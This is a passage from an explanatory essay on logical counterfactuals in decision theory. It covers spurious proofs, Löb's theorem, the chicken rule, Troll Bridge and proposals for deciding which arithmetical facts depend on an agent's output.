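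With this design, the program doesn't need to recognise copies of itself in advance. If a predictor's code contains a disguised copy, any proof about the payoffs has to account for it. Soares and Fallenstein offer the design as a definition of a good choice, not as practical software, because no ordinary program can always tell whether a proof exists. A runnable version would only search for proofs up to some length.

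A program with a long but limited proof search does well in the bet on what PA proves about the program's output. It first looks for a proof that either bet pays $10. If it found one for Bet 1, it would take Bet 1 and lose $1. If it found one for Bet 2, it would take Bet 2 and win only $1. In both cases PA would have proved something false, so neither proof exists, assuming that the Peano axioms are true. For the same reason, there is no proof that Bet 1 pays $1. But PA does prove that Bet 2 pays $1, since PA can verify the output of any program that halts. The program finds this proof, takes Bet 2 and wins $1.

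*Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, an online post, reduces the idea to two sentences of arithmetic, A for the agent's act and U for the outcome it wants. A is defined to be true exactly when PA proves "if A, then U". This definition is circular, but provability logic, the logic of the phrase "PA proves", guarantees that some sentence, called a *fixed point*, satisfies it. If U is the same sentence as A, the fixed point is true, so the agent acts and gets what it wants. If U is "not A", the fixed point is false (as long as PA is consistent), so the agent refrains and again gets what it wants.

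An odd case arises when U is false whatever the agent does. A is then true exactly when PA proves "not A". If A were true, PA could prove it, so PA would prove both A and "not A" and would be inconsistent. Conversely, an inconsistent PA proves everything, including "not A", which makes A true. So the agent acts if and only if PA is inconsistent. This link doesn't matter here, because the outcome is bad either way, but it causes problems when the payoffs depend on PA's consistency.

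### Conditionals that hold because the act never happens

In classical logic, "if X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, so refuting X proves "if X, then Y" for every Y. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the danger with an environment that pays 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low, and a program that always returns Low. PA proves that this program doesn't return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3. Someone who searched for proofs to find this program's best option might settle on Med.

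The trouble gets worse when a program searches for proofs about itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses the *5-and-10 problem*, in which an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. The agent is a program that looks for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds such a proof with x larger than y, and otherwise takes the $10. If the program searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, even though this rule looks safe. The explanation uses Löb's theorem (1955), which is closely related to an earlier theorem of Gödel's.

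### What PA can't prove about itself

PA is consistent if no derivation from its axioms ends in 0 = 1. Since numbers can code derivations, the claim that PA is consistent is itself arithmetical. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that if PA is consistent, then PA doesn't prove that it is.

The lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* derive Gödel's second theorem from his first. The first theorem uses a sentence G that is true exactly when PA doesn't prove it, and shows that a consistent PA doesn't prove G. PA can carry out this argument too, so it proves "if PA is consistent, then PA doesn't prove G". If PA also proved its own consistency, it would prove that it doesn't prove G. It would then prove G itself, which it can do only if it is inconsistent.

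Löb's theorem is about sentences of the form "if PA proves S, then S is true". If PA proves this for some sentence S, then PA proves S itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) explains that this is surprising because we tend to accept such sentences for every S, whether or not we know that S is true. For example, let S be the false sum "6288 + 1048 = 7337". We would accept that if PA proved this sum, the sum would be correct. But if PA could prove that implication, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove the false sum. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where S is "0 = 1".

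True axioms are always consistent, because a contradiction can't follow from truths, but consistent axioms can be false. For example, suppose PA is consistent and we add the axiom "PA is inconsistent". The enlarged theory is also consistent, because PA can't refute the new axiom, but the new axiom is false. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, points out that an agent who reasons within a system can rely on each of its axioms in turn, but can't affirm that everything the system proves is true, or even that the system is consistent.

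To see why the program takes the $5, let S be the sentence "if the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose PA proves S.
2. The program finds the proof and takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half of S is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
5. So if PA proves S, then S is true.

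This argument can be formalized in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves S, and the program finds the proof and takes the $5. Because the search is limited, the argument strictly needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* provides. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. More computation doesn't help the program, because S is true as long as the program acts on it.

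Löb's theorem can also help agents that reason about themselves. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses it to get cooperation between programs that can read each other's code. In a recent version of the result, from *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), a program cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate. When the program plays a copy of itself, Löb's theorem guarantees that this proof exists, so both cooperate even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead looks for rules of knowledge and belief under which the theorem can't be derived. Such rules may suit an agent whose beliefs aren't just what PA proves, but Löb's theorem still holds for PA.

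### Doing whatever you can prove you won't do

The usual remedy for spurious proofs is the *chicken rule*, which makes a program do an act at once if it can prove that it won't. Suppose PA proved that the program won't do the act. The program would find the proof and do the act. PA could verify this, so PA would prove both that the program does the act and that it doesn't. If PA is consistent, then, it never proves that the program won't do the act, so it can't prove a conditional about the act just by refuting the "if" part.

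In the 5-and-10 problem, a proof of S would now make S false. According to S, the program gets $0 if it takes the $10, but the environment's code pays it $10 for doing so. It can't get both amounts, so if PA proved S, PA would also prove that the program doesn't take the $10. By the chicken rule, the program would then take the $10 and get $10, contrary to S. The fifth line of the argument above therefore no longer follows, and Löb's theorem no longer applies.

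Soares and Fallenstein's program follows the rule without having it written into its code. If PA proved that the program wouldn't do some act, PA would also prove that the act brings the best possible payoff, and the program would do it. A comment on *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* adds an exception for when the program has already found a different act with the best payoff and stopped searching. PA can then prove that the program doesn't do the remaining acts, but this is harmless because the program already gets the best payoff.

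### Garrabrant's conjecture about proof length

Scott Garrabrant suggested comparing the lengths of proofs as a different way to separate real consequences from spurious ones. In the 5-and-10 problem, the proof that taking the $10 brings $10 is very short because it uses only the environment's code. The spurious proof that it brings $0 has to establish what the agent's program does. Garrabrant conjectured that if the shortest proof of "if X, then Y" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "if X, then not Y", then Y really would be true if X were.

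Sam Eisenstat found a counterexample, and a simplified version appears in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. A program can take act 1 or act 2, with these payoffs:

| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Act 2 | 5 | 5 |

The program takes act 1 if PA proves "if I take act 1, I get 10". Otherwise it takes act 2. PA can prove, by the following argument, that if the program takes act 1, it gets 0.

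1. Suppose the program takes act 1 and gets something other than 0.
2. By the payoff table, PA is consistent.
3. By the program's code, PA proves "if the program takes act 1, it gets 10".
4. PA can verify that this proof exists and that the program therefore takes act 1. So PA proves that the program takes act 1.
5. Putting these together, PA proves that the program gets 10.
6. Act 1 pays 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
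7. By Gödel's second theorem, PA is inconsistent, which contradicts line 2.

Since act 1 yields 0 only if PA is inconsistent, PA also proves "if the program takes act 1, PA is inconsistent". In fact PA is consistent, and the program takes act 2 and gets 5.

PA proves that act 1 yields 0. It has no proof of any length that act 1 would yield anything else, because it can't prove its own consistency. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including the sentence that the program looks for, and the program would take act 1 and get 0. By Garrabrant's conjecture, if the program had taken act 1, it would have got 0 and PA would have been inconsistent. This seems plainly wrong, because PA is consistent and act 1 would therefore have yielded 10.

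Eisenstat also has a version in which both proofs exist, so their lengths can be compared. Suppose the program searches only proofs up to length *n*. The argument that act 1 yields 0 still works, and its length grows only with the logarithm of *n*. PA can now also prove that act 1 yields 10, because running the program shows that it takes act 2, and "if the program takes act 1, it gets 10" is true when its "if" part is false. But every such proof must be longer than *n*, because the program would find any proof of length *n* or less and take act 1.

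Eisenstat locates the mistake at line 3, which is an inference from the act back to its cause. The program takes act 1 because its search has succeeded, so someone who learned that it had taken act 1 could infer that the search had succeeded. But an intervention on a causal graph doesn't allow that backward inference, as with the flame and the knob of the gas grill. Eisenstat's example shows we don't yet have a good counterpart of causal intervention for logic.

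*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to repair the conjecture by adding the premise "PA is consistent" to the supposition that the program takes act 1. These premises lead to a contradiction in PA, so both payoffs still follow from them. But the proof of 10 is now very short because it only needs the payoff table, while the proof of 0 has to use Gödel's second theorem. This gives the right answer, but only because someone has decided beforehand that PA's consistency is upstream. Eisenstat also found a counterexample to the revised conjecture. A later post, *Counterfactual Induction*, still builds on proof length, using a variant of logical induction.

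### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's post *Troll Bridge* presents another of Eisenstat's results as a story. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow it up if and only if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. The agent gets 10 if it crosses safely, −10 if the bridge blows up, and 0 if it goes through the stream instead. In the first version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent.

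The agent searches for proofs about its payoffs, starting with the highest payoff and considering crossing before not crossing. If it finds nothing, it doesn't cross. PA proves that crossing brings −10:

1. Suppose PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. By the agent's code, it crosses only if PA proves that crossing brings 10 or that crossing brings 0.
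4. Crossing can't bring two different payoffs, so PA proves that the agent doesn't cross.
5. PA then also proves "if the agent crosses, it gets 10", because the "if" part is false. This is the first sentence the agent looks for, so PA can verify that the agent finds a proof of it and crosses.
6. PA now proves both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't, so PA is inconsistent.
7. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

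Lines 2 to 7 show that, given line 1, the agent gets −10 if it crosses. So if PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", then that sentence is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves the sentence. It also proves that not crossing brings 0, so the agent stays off the bridge. (Demski's layout of this proof applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses. A reader of the post objected that this step isn't valid in general. The order above avoids the problem.)

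Demski doesn't blame this agent for staying off the bridge. It acts only on proofs, the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and PA can't prove its own consistency. But the agent's reason for not crossing looks crazy to him. It should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, yet it is certain that the bridge would blow up, as if it could control whether PA is consistent.

The reader who objected to Demski's use of Löb's theorem had first argued that the proof fails if the agent crosses by default. Demski answers by changing the troll so that it also blows up the bridge if the agent crosses by default. The agent then no longer reasons as if it controlled PA, but it still expects an explosion for a circular reason.

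### An agent that weighs risks

Demski shows that an agent that uses probabilities can still fail to cross. This may be surprising, because an agent that thought there was a 1% chance of an explosion would value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8.

This agent assigns probability 0 to whatever its logic refutes and probability 1 to whatever it proves. It follows a version of the chicken rule, so if it assigns probability 0 to crossing, it crosses, and if it assigns probability 0 to not crossing, it doesn't cross. Otherwise it picks the act with the higher expected utility, and doesn't cross if they tie. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because it assigned probability 0 to crossing.

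Suppose the agent's logic proves that crossing brings −10, and the agent crosses anyway. It was certain of the −10, so higher expected utility can't be why it crossed. It must have given crossing probability 0, and the troll blows up the bridge in that case. So if there is a proof that crossing brings −10, crossing does bring −10, and by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. The agent is then certain of an explosion and doesn't cross. It would make the same choice if the explosion brought only −0.000001, because it isn't weighing a risk.

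Experience doesn't protect the agent either. Garrabrant and colleagues show that their logical inductor learns to expect that longer and longer searches for a contradiction in PA will fail. Demski considers an agent that uses this method, sometimes explores at random, and faces one bridge after another. The troll now punishes random crossings too. The agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the Löbian proof and stops crossing.

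Demski describes the result as a catch-22. Agents that reason about their own code need something like the chicken rule to avoid spurious proofs, but the troll can punish them for following it. In the first version of the problem, the agent's code contains no such rule, but line 5 still relies on the same behavior, since a proof that the agent doesn't cross leads it to cross.

### True axioms in a world where PA is inconsistent

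In Eisenstat's example and in Troll Bridge, PA proves that if the agent does a certain act, PA is inconsistent. If an agent treats whatever PA proves about an act as what would happen if it did the act, then PA's consistency is downstream of the agent's choice. Most people find this absurd, since nobody can make 0 = 1 derivable by crossing a bridge.

When the agent supposes that it crosses, what changes is a claim about what the Peano axioms prove. The agent still uses all the axioms, and none of them becomes false. There are mathematical structures where every Peano axiom is true and the sentence "PA is inconsistent" is true too. These structures contain extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, and one of the extra numbers serves as the code for a derivation of 0 = 1. It doesn't correspond to a derivation that anyone could write down, but the axioms don't rule it out.

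This should worry Kollin's critics, who recommend Bet 2 because, they argue, the axioms are upstream but what they prove about an algorithm is downstream. The same is true in Troll Bridge, except that the downstream theorem is 0 = 1. If the critics let PA's theorems vary with an agent's output, they need a reason to let only some of them vary. Provability doesn't give them one, because a program that searches for proofs takes the right bet but also refuses to cross a safe bridge.

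Demski compares the agent to a follower of EDT. In the standard *smoking lesion* problem, a lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent may refuse to smoke because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. In Troll Bridge, inconsistency corresponds to the lesion, because it would cause both the crossing and the explosion. In both cases, the agent adds the act to what it knows and asks what follows, as if it had observed the act instead of choosing it.

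### Is the agent's reasoning really mistaken?

Several readers of *Troll Bridge* defend the agent. One restates its reasoning in a way that sounds quite sane: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I must have proved that I'm consistent, so I'm inconsistent and the bridge will blow up. Demski agrees that the reasoning isn't obviously pathological, but he doesn't think it's obviously sane either.

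The same reader denies that the agent treats itself as controlling anything. They compare crossing to casting a fictional curse that requires an already damaged soul but needn't cause the damage. Only an inconsistent agent would cross, but crossing doesn't make it inconsistent. Demski replies that the agent acts as if it had control, just as an EDT agent who refuses to smoke acts as if smoking caused the lesion, whatever either agent would say about causes.

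Another reader thinks the agent's conditional is right for someone watching the agent but wrong for the agent. If we know the agent's code and see it step onto the bridge, we should conclude that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. But when the agent is deciding, it should consider only what crossing would cause. This seems to explain both why the proof is valid and why the agent shouldn't act on it.

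A bolder defender accepts that the agent controls PA's consistency but claims that everything else controls it too. If an agent that reasons with PA saw a rolling ball both stop and keep rolling, it would have a contradiction. The defender argues that the agent can't rule this out, since it can't prove that PA is consistent. Demski replies that the agent can rule it out, because PA proves that nothing both happens and doesn't happen. The agent can therefore be certain that the world contains no contradiction and still be unsure whether one can be derived from PA's axioms.

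Demski also offered an analogy with chess. A player sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, and that she should therefore avoid the sacrifice. A critic pointed out that if her skill varies from day to day, making an odd-looking move may be a sensible reason to expect more mistakes. Demski conceded this but maintained that it is crazy to think a move is bad only because making it would show that she plays badly, when the only evidence that she plays badly is that she would make that move.

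The concession helps the agent that acts only on proofs, since that agent can't prove the bridge is safe and so has an independent reason to stay off it. It doesn't help the agent that weighs risks. That agent has no prior reason to think that crossing is dumb, and no reason at all to be certain of it, so its reasoning seems circular. The risk-weighing agent is therefore the stronger case against inferring dependence from provability.

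### How an agent could cross

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski argues that an agent can cross if it doesn't calculate what would happen if it acted from what its act implies. Suppose it expects 10 from crossing. Even if it proved that crossing implies −10, it would still expect 10 and cross. It would then be crossing because it thought that was a good idea, so the troll would leave the bridge alone.

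This blocks the Löbian argument, which requires showing that if there is a proof that crossing brings −10, then crossing does bring −10. For the new agent this doesn't follow, because it could cross safely despite the proof. Löb's theorem therefore doesn't apply, and the agent never finds such a proof. It can expect 10 from crossing whether it uses its separate notion or conditions on crossing. The two expectations would differ only in a hypothetical situation that never arises.

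Demski wants an agent's separate expectations to agree with its ordinary conditional expectations in real situations, because an agent whose two expectations differ can be sold a set of bets that is certain to lose. The agent would have to learn the separate expectations from experience, for example by crossing many similar bridges. The learning rules would have to be strict enough to bring the two into line in real situations but loose enough to let them differ in the hypothetical case. Demski hasn't yet constructed an agent like this.

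One critic objects that the agent would be ignoring conclusive evidence if it still expected 10 after proving that crossing implies −10. Demski accepts that some such sacrifice is necessary, because any agent whose expectations always follow what it can prove will fail at Troll Bridge. But the agent's expectations would still have to match what happens whenever it crosses. A troll could also punish any agent whose two expectations differ even hypothetically. Demski thinks this would spoil the problem, because the troll would then punish everyone who doesn't decide as EDT does, and staying off the bridge would obviously be right.

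FDT already has a separate notion of what would happen, because an FDT agent uses a dependency graph instead of searching for proofs. If her graph has no arrow from her algorithm's output to PA's consistency, she can suppose that she crosses while PA stays consistent, so she crosses. But to take Bet 2, she needs an arrow from that output to what PA proves about it. Her graph can include this arrow and omit the other. Then, whichever output she supposes, she also supposes that PA proves her algorithm has that output and that PA never proves 0 = 1. However, she can't justify this choice of arrows by pointing to what PA proves, and FDT's definition doesn't specify another basis for it.

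## What could settle which mathematical facts depend on which?

An FDT agent who faces the bet on arithmetic has to decide whether P, the claim that PA proves her algorithm returns Bet 2, depends on what the algorithm returns. If it does, she takes Bet 2, and if it doesn't, she takes Bet 1. She can't use provability to decide this, because an agent that does so also refuses to cross a safe bridge. Philosophers and decision theorists have suggested several other rules, mostly for other purposes. A useful rule would tell her whether P depends on her algorithm's output without her first having to decide which bet is right.

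### Do axioms come before theorems?

Kollin's thought that nothing could be further upstream than the Peano axioms suggests that theorems depend on axioms and never the reverse. This rule has a problem, because a single theory can have several lists of axioms.

The usual axioms of PA include induction. We could replace it with the *least-number principle*, which is that if any number has a property, there is a smallest number that has it. We would also need to add an axiom that every number except zero is the successor of some number, which is a theorem under the usual axioms. We can then prove induction from the new axioms as follows.

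1. Suppose zero has a property, and the successor of every number with the property has it too.
2. Suppose some number lacks the property. By the least-number principle, there is a smallest number that lacks it. Call it k.
3. Zero has the property, so k isn't zero, and k is therefore the successor of some number m.
4. Since m is smaller than k, m has the property.
5. By line 1, k has it as well, which contradicts line 2. So every number has the property.

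The usual Peano axioms also prove the least-number principle. Suppose there is no smallest number with a certain property. Then zero lacks the property, because nothing is smaller than zero. If every number up to n lacks it, then n + 1 lacks it too, because otherwise n + 1 would be the smallest number with the property. By induction, no number has the property.

The two lists of axioms therefore have the same theorems. Induction is an axiom on one list and the least-number principle is a theorem, while on the other list the roles are reversed. If axioms are upstream of theorems, then which principle depends on the other varies with the list we choose.

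A more artificial list of axioms makes the problem worse. Let f be the agent's algorithm, and suppose that it in fact returns Bet 2. We can replace the axiom "zero is not the successor of any number" with "zero is not the successor of any number, and f returns Bet 2". PA already proves the second half, so the theorems stay the same. But the algorithm's output is now part of an axiom, so an agent who holds the axioms fixed can't suppose that f returns anything else. The new axiom doesn't follow from the rest of the list, so we can't reject it as redundant. We would have to reject it as unnatural, which assumes that we already know which arithmetical facts the others depend on.

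Even if everyone agreed on a list of axioms, the rule wouldn't decide the bet. "f returns Bet 2" and P are both theorems of PA, so the rule places both downstream of the axioms but doesn't order them relative to each other.

One-way implications are a poor guide to dependence. On the gas grill, well-done meat implies a lit flame but not the reverse, yet the meat doesn't light the flame. There is a similar one-way implication in what PA can prove about programs in general. PA proves that whenever a program returns an output, PA proves that it does. PA doesn't prove the general converse, that whenever PA proves a program returns an output, the program really does return it. If it did, it would also prove its own consistency. This one-way implication from outputs to proofs seems to favour Bet 2, but it is poor evidence of which depends on which.

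### Similarity between impossible worlds

The account of conditionals that Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed considers only possible worlds. Since f does not return Bet 1 in any of them, every conditional that begins "if f returned Bet 1" is trivially true. The standard repair is to add impossible worlds, as Berto and colleagues do. In the extended account given in Bjerring's *On Counterpossibles*, "if A were true, C would be true" is true when some possible or impossible world where A and C are both true is closer to ours than any world where A is true and C is false.

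FDT's creators cite Bjerring. In the discussion of *Betting on Logic*, Kollin takes the citation as a sign that they want a precise theory of this kind, but another participant replies that they clearly have no specific method in mind.

Bjerring treats a world as a set of sentences and asks which sets to allow. Many philosophers have assumed that an impossible world is inconsistent but complete, so that it contains each sentence or its negation. Bjerring shows that this assumption gives false results when we suppose that a different logic is correct, such as intuitionistic logic. That logic lacks the principle that every sentence is either true or false, but it rules out contradictions just as classical logic does. If intuitionistic logic were correct and "A and B" were true, A would be true. The closest complete world that makes this conditional true has to be inconsistent somewhere. Perhaps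 it contains both C and "not C". The extended account then implies that C and "not C" would both be true if intuitionistic logic were correct, which is false.

Ties between worlds don't help. Suppose two worlds are equally close, one with a contradiction about C and the other with a contradiction about D. The account no longer implies that either contradiction would be true, but it also doesn't imply, as it should, that C and "not C" would never both be true.

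Bjerring suggests grouping worlds by their logic instead. Each world contains everything that follows from its sentences according to some logic. Bjerring requires that every logically possible world be closer to ours than any logically impossible one, and that if a supposition presupposes a particular logic, the worlds with that logic be the closest. Beyond this, Bjerring leaves closeness largely to intuition and context.

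Bjerring discusses logic and sets mathematical falsehoods aside, but the first condition matters for arithmetic too. As with Huang and Wen's two kinds of impossibility, if f returns Bet 1 in a world that obeys classical logic, an axiom must fail there. The first condition makes such worlds closer than any world where logic fails, so an agent who follows this account can't hold all the axioms fixed, although Kollin and the critics both assume that she does.

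The account doesn't tell her what happens to P. Compare two worlds where f returns Bet 1:

- In the first, PA still proves that f returns Bet 2. P is true and Bet 1 wins $10. This world keeps an actual fact about PA, but PA is now wrong about a program.
- In the second, PA proves that f returns Bet 1. P is false and Bet 1 loses $1. This world changes the fact about PA and keeps the principle that PA is right about programs.

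Which world is more like ours depends on whether particular facts count for more than general principles. Lewis had to make a similar choice between preserving the past and preserving the laws of nature, and he could point out that one small violation of those laws preserves an enormous amount of history. Here the agent must give up either one fact or one principle to keep the other, and Bjerring's conditions don't favour either option.

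Rasmussen (2016), in *Counterpossibles and the nature of impossible worlds*, argues, against Bjerring, that any inconsistent set of sentences should count as an impossible world. Rasmussen thinks a badly behaved world does no harm if it is so far from ours that we rarely have to consult it. This view relies even more on closeness, but Rasmussen doesn't propose principles for measuring it. Whoever is right, the agent still doesn't know which world is closer, so the dispute makes little difference to the bet.

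### Giving the words a different meaning

Kocurek first asks whether an FDT agent needs impossible suppositions at all. Like some of Kollin's critics, Kocurek points out that the agent could instead suppose she runs a different algorithm. Kocurek then identifies the assumption that rules this out, which is that the agent must remain certain she runs her actual function, whatever output she supposes.

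Few people could satisfy this assumption, because few can inspect how they make decisions. Kocurek allows for someone who has learned her own algorithm through years of therapy or a series of brain scans. The assumption is more plausible for artificial agents that can read their own source code, and FDT's creators developed the theory with such agents in mind. For everyone else, Kocurek thinks the possible supposition is enough to get FDT's usual verdicts, such as one-boxing. (It does leave out the alien on the far side of the universe who arrived at the same algorithm independently.)

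For agents who do know their own code, Kocurek doubts that any one ordering of worlds or any one graph will work in every case, and suggests tailoring orderings and graphs to particular uses. Artificial agents might learn which graphs earn them the most. In the bet on arithmetic, such learning would favour an arrow from the output to P, since agents with that arrow win $1 each time and agents without it lose $1.

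But learning from results can also produce arrows that nearly everyone rejects. In the termite letter problem, agents who receive the letter and pay lose $1,000, while those who receive it and refuse lose $1,000,000, because the predictor writes to refusers only when their houses have termites. An agent who learned only from cases where a letter arrived would conclude that paying keeps termites away. She avoids this mistake if she also counts the cases where no letter came, so she needs to know which cases to count before she can learn the graph.

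Kocurek himself prefers to treat an impossible supposition as a change in what words mean. To decide what would follow from it, we look for a reading of the words and a world that together make the supposition true. We then check whether the rest of the conditional is true on the same reading.

*Contaminated Worlds Theory* gives several readings of the supposition that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. The plus sign might have an exception for this one pair, or it might stand for another operation, such as subtraction. "1048" might name a different number. The numerals to the right of the equals sign might be in base 16, in which case we would write the same sum as 1CA8. "7336" is the wrong answer here on every reading, but the readings differ on many other sums.

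In the bet, we could read "f" as a name for some program that returns Bet 1. If we read it that way inside P too, PA proves that f returns Bet 1, so P is false and the agent should take Bet 2. But P might contain the program's full code instead of its name. If we keep that code unchanged, P is still true and Bet 1 looks better. Kocurek says that people consider only a small set of reasonable readings and that context decides which, so "not anything goes", but both readings here seem reasonable.

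The same idea gives Kocurek an answer to Schwarz's objection that impossible suppositions make an agent's probabilities incoherent. Within a supposition, the agent's word "not" may change its meaning, while a theorist describing her keeps using the classical "not". If she supposes that A and "not A" are both true, she gives probability 1 to A and to what *she* calls "not A", but probability 0 to what the theorist calls "not A". Her probabilities therefore add up correctly in the theorist's language. This removes the formal objection, but it doesn't help her choose between the two readings of P.

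### What explains what in mathematics

Baron and colleagues model their cicada example with equations like the ones for the gas grill, with mathematical facts among the variables. If changing a mathematical fact changes a physical one, the mathematical fact helps to explain the physical one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* lists other cases, such as the hexagonal cells of a honeycomb. In these cases it's clear which fact would depend on which, because what bees build doesn't explain geometry.

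The bet requires a direction of dependence between two mathematical facts. Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2020), in *A Counterfactual Approach to Explanation in Mathematics*, extend their method to cases where one mathematical fact explains another. Suppose we apply this method to the bet, holding fixed the principle that PA proves the output of every program that halts and proves nothing false about that output.

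If we change f's output to Bet 1, PA no longer proves that f returns Bet 2, so P becomes false, and the output seems to explain P. But if we start by supposing that P is false, the same principle implies that f doesn't return Bet 2, and P seems to explain the output. The grill's equations prevent this reversal. The flame is alone on the left of its equation, so changing the flame doesn't change the gas level. We could write a similar equation with P on the left and the output on the right, but we would then be assuming that P depends on the output, which is what we wanted to find out.

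Applying Baron and colleagues' account to FDT could also be circular. They use claims about what would be true if mathematics were different to say what explains what, but an FDT agent would have to rely on claims about what explains what to decide what would be true if her output were different. To avoid this, she needs an independent reason to think that outputs explain proofs.

*Mathematical counterfactuals with number-theoretic antecedents and extra-mathematical explanation* adds that once we alter the structure of the numbers, it is unclear how the second half of such a conditional follows from the first. P is especially vulnerable to this problem because numbers also encode derivations. In an altered arithmetic, the number that used to encode a proof about f might not encode a proof of anything.

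### An operator for logical facts

The most explicit procedure so far is Hebbar's in *Operationalizing FDT*. It has three steps.

1. Write down an intuitive guess at the graph that connects the relevant logical facts.
2. Compare the graph with the agent's probabilities. Wherever the graph implies that two facts are independent, given some others, the probabilities should agree. If they don't, revise the graph.
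3. To suppose an output, forget any observations of facts downstream of it, cut the arrows that lead into it, and condition on it.

Hebbar admits that the first step relies on intuition and that a proper formal version would not need it. The second step works only while the agent is unsure about the facts, because she can't find a correlation between things she knows for certain. If she knows too much, she might return to an earlier state of belief, perhaps an earlier stage of Garrabrant and colleagues' logical inductor.

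Alternatively, she could compare proofs. Hebbar suggests treating two facts as related if their shortest proofs share parts, so that a proof of both is shorter than the two separate proofs combined. By this measure, f's output and P are very closely related, because the natural way to prove P is to write out the derivation that f returns Bet 2 and check it. But the measure is symmetric, so the agent can't use it to determine which fact depends on the other.

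She needs a third fact to find the direction. Suppose rain and a garden sprinkler are unrelated, but either will make the grass wet. Once we know the grass is wet, learning that the sprinkler was off makes us more confident that it rained. Two facts that become related only when we learn a third normally both cause it, so the arrows run from the rain and the sprinkler to the grass.

If the agent is certain that PA is consistent, then P is true exactly when f returns Bet 2. Anything she learns about one is equally evidence about the other, so no third fact can help her tell which depends on which. Hebbar's test can do more if she slightly doubts that PA is consistent. Suppose she gives a 1% chance to PA being inconsistent and thinks that f's output has nothing to do with whether it is. If PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, so P is true whatever f returns.

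Learning f's output would then give her no evidence about PA's consistency. But if she already knew that P was true and then learned that f returns Bet 1, she could conclude that PA is inconsistent. This is the same pattern as in the example of the rain, the sprinkler and the grass, with P corresponding to the grass. So arrows run to P from both f's output and PA's consistency. An arrow from P to the output would be wrong, because the output would then be evidence about consistency even before she knew that P was true.

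With these arrows, the agent takes Bet 2. When she supposes that f returns Bet 1, P has a probability of 1%, and Bet 1 is worth 0.01 × $10 − 0.99 × $1 = −$0.89. When she supposes that f returns Bet 2, P is certain and Bet 2 is worth $1. Her graph also has no arrow from her output to PA's consistency, so she doesn't treat her choice as making PA inconsistent. This seems to be the best available argument for the graph that Kollin's critics need.

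One weakness of the argument is that the same pattern could arise if both the output and P depended on some further fact. The axioms can't be that fact, since she already knows them. The step-by-step run of f might be, but a supporter of FDT would say that setting the output also sets the run. The argument also assumes she thinks the output and PA's consistency are unrelated. The agent in Troll Bridge stops thinking this when it finds the proof that crossing means PA is inconsistent, so it would have to go back to its beliefs from before then.

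Kollin could object, more fundamentally, that patterns in the agent's beliefs reflect how she learns about arithmetic, and that which arithmetical facts depend on which should not vary with her doubts. This would not persuade Hebbar, who thinks that patterns of independence are the only part of causality that matters.

The third step leaves a choice open as well. Hebbar considers a version where the agent forgets what is downstream but doesn't cut the arrows into the output. Provided that she hasn't yet seen a proof about herself, the two versions recommend these bets:

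| | Arrow from the output to P | Arrow from P to the output |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the arrows into the output | Bet 2 | Bet 1 |
| Leave them in place | Bet 2 | Bet 2 |

If the agent leaves the arrows in place, she takes Bet 2 whichever way they point. But she also behaves much like an EDT agent. Hebbar describes someone who discovers, early in life, a proof that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money has no influence on when she dies. She burns it if she leaves the arrows in place, but not if she cuts them. Hebbar is unsure which version is better. Someone who wants FDT to refuse to pay when the termite letter arrives should cut the arrows.

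### Does the direction depend on the question?

One participant in the discussion of *Betting on Logic* thinks that any rule meant to hold for every agent will fail. Different questions can lead us to imagine different results from the same mathematical change. What counts as upstream depends on what we treat as the change and what we treat as a response to it.

Suppose someone asks what two sound calculators would show if 6288 + 1048 were 7337. We let the displays follow the sum and answer that both would show 7337. Now suppose a student asks why the sum can't be 7337. We hold the axioms fixed and derive 0 = 1. We supposed the same false sum both times, but we had no reason to think about the axioms when answering the first question or the displays when answering the second.

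In the bet, the agent is asking what to do, so she varies her algorithm's output. P is about that output, so it seems natural for P to change with it. A logician asking whether PA could be wrong about f would instead hold P fixed and vary the output.

Kollin replies that this would make FDT very uninteresting, since it seems one could then get any recommendation one liked. The participant answers that a rule can be vague and rely on common sense without allowing every answer. On this view, a formal FDT agent would have standards for working out impossible suppositions as they came up, rather than one fixed method.

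To test both claims, we can add a third possibility to the two graphs of the bet, again for an agent who starts out 90% confident of P:

| What happens to P | Value of Bet 1 | Value of Bet 2 |
|---|---|---|
| It matches the supposed output | −$1 | $1 |
| It keeps its probability | $8.90 | −$0.10 |
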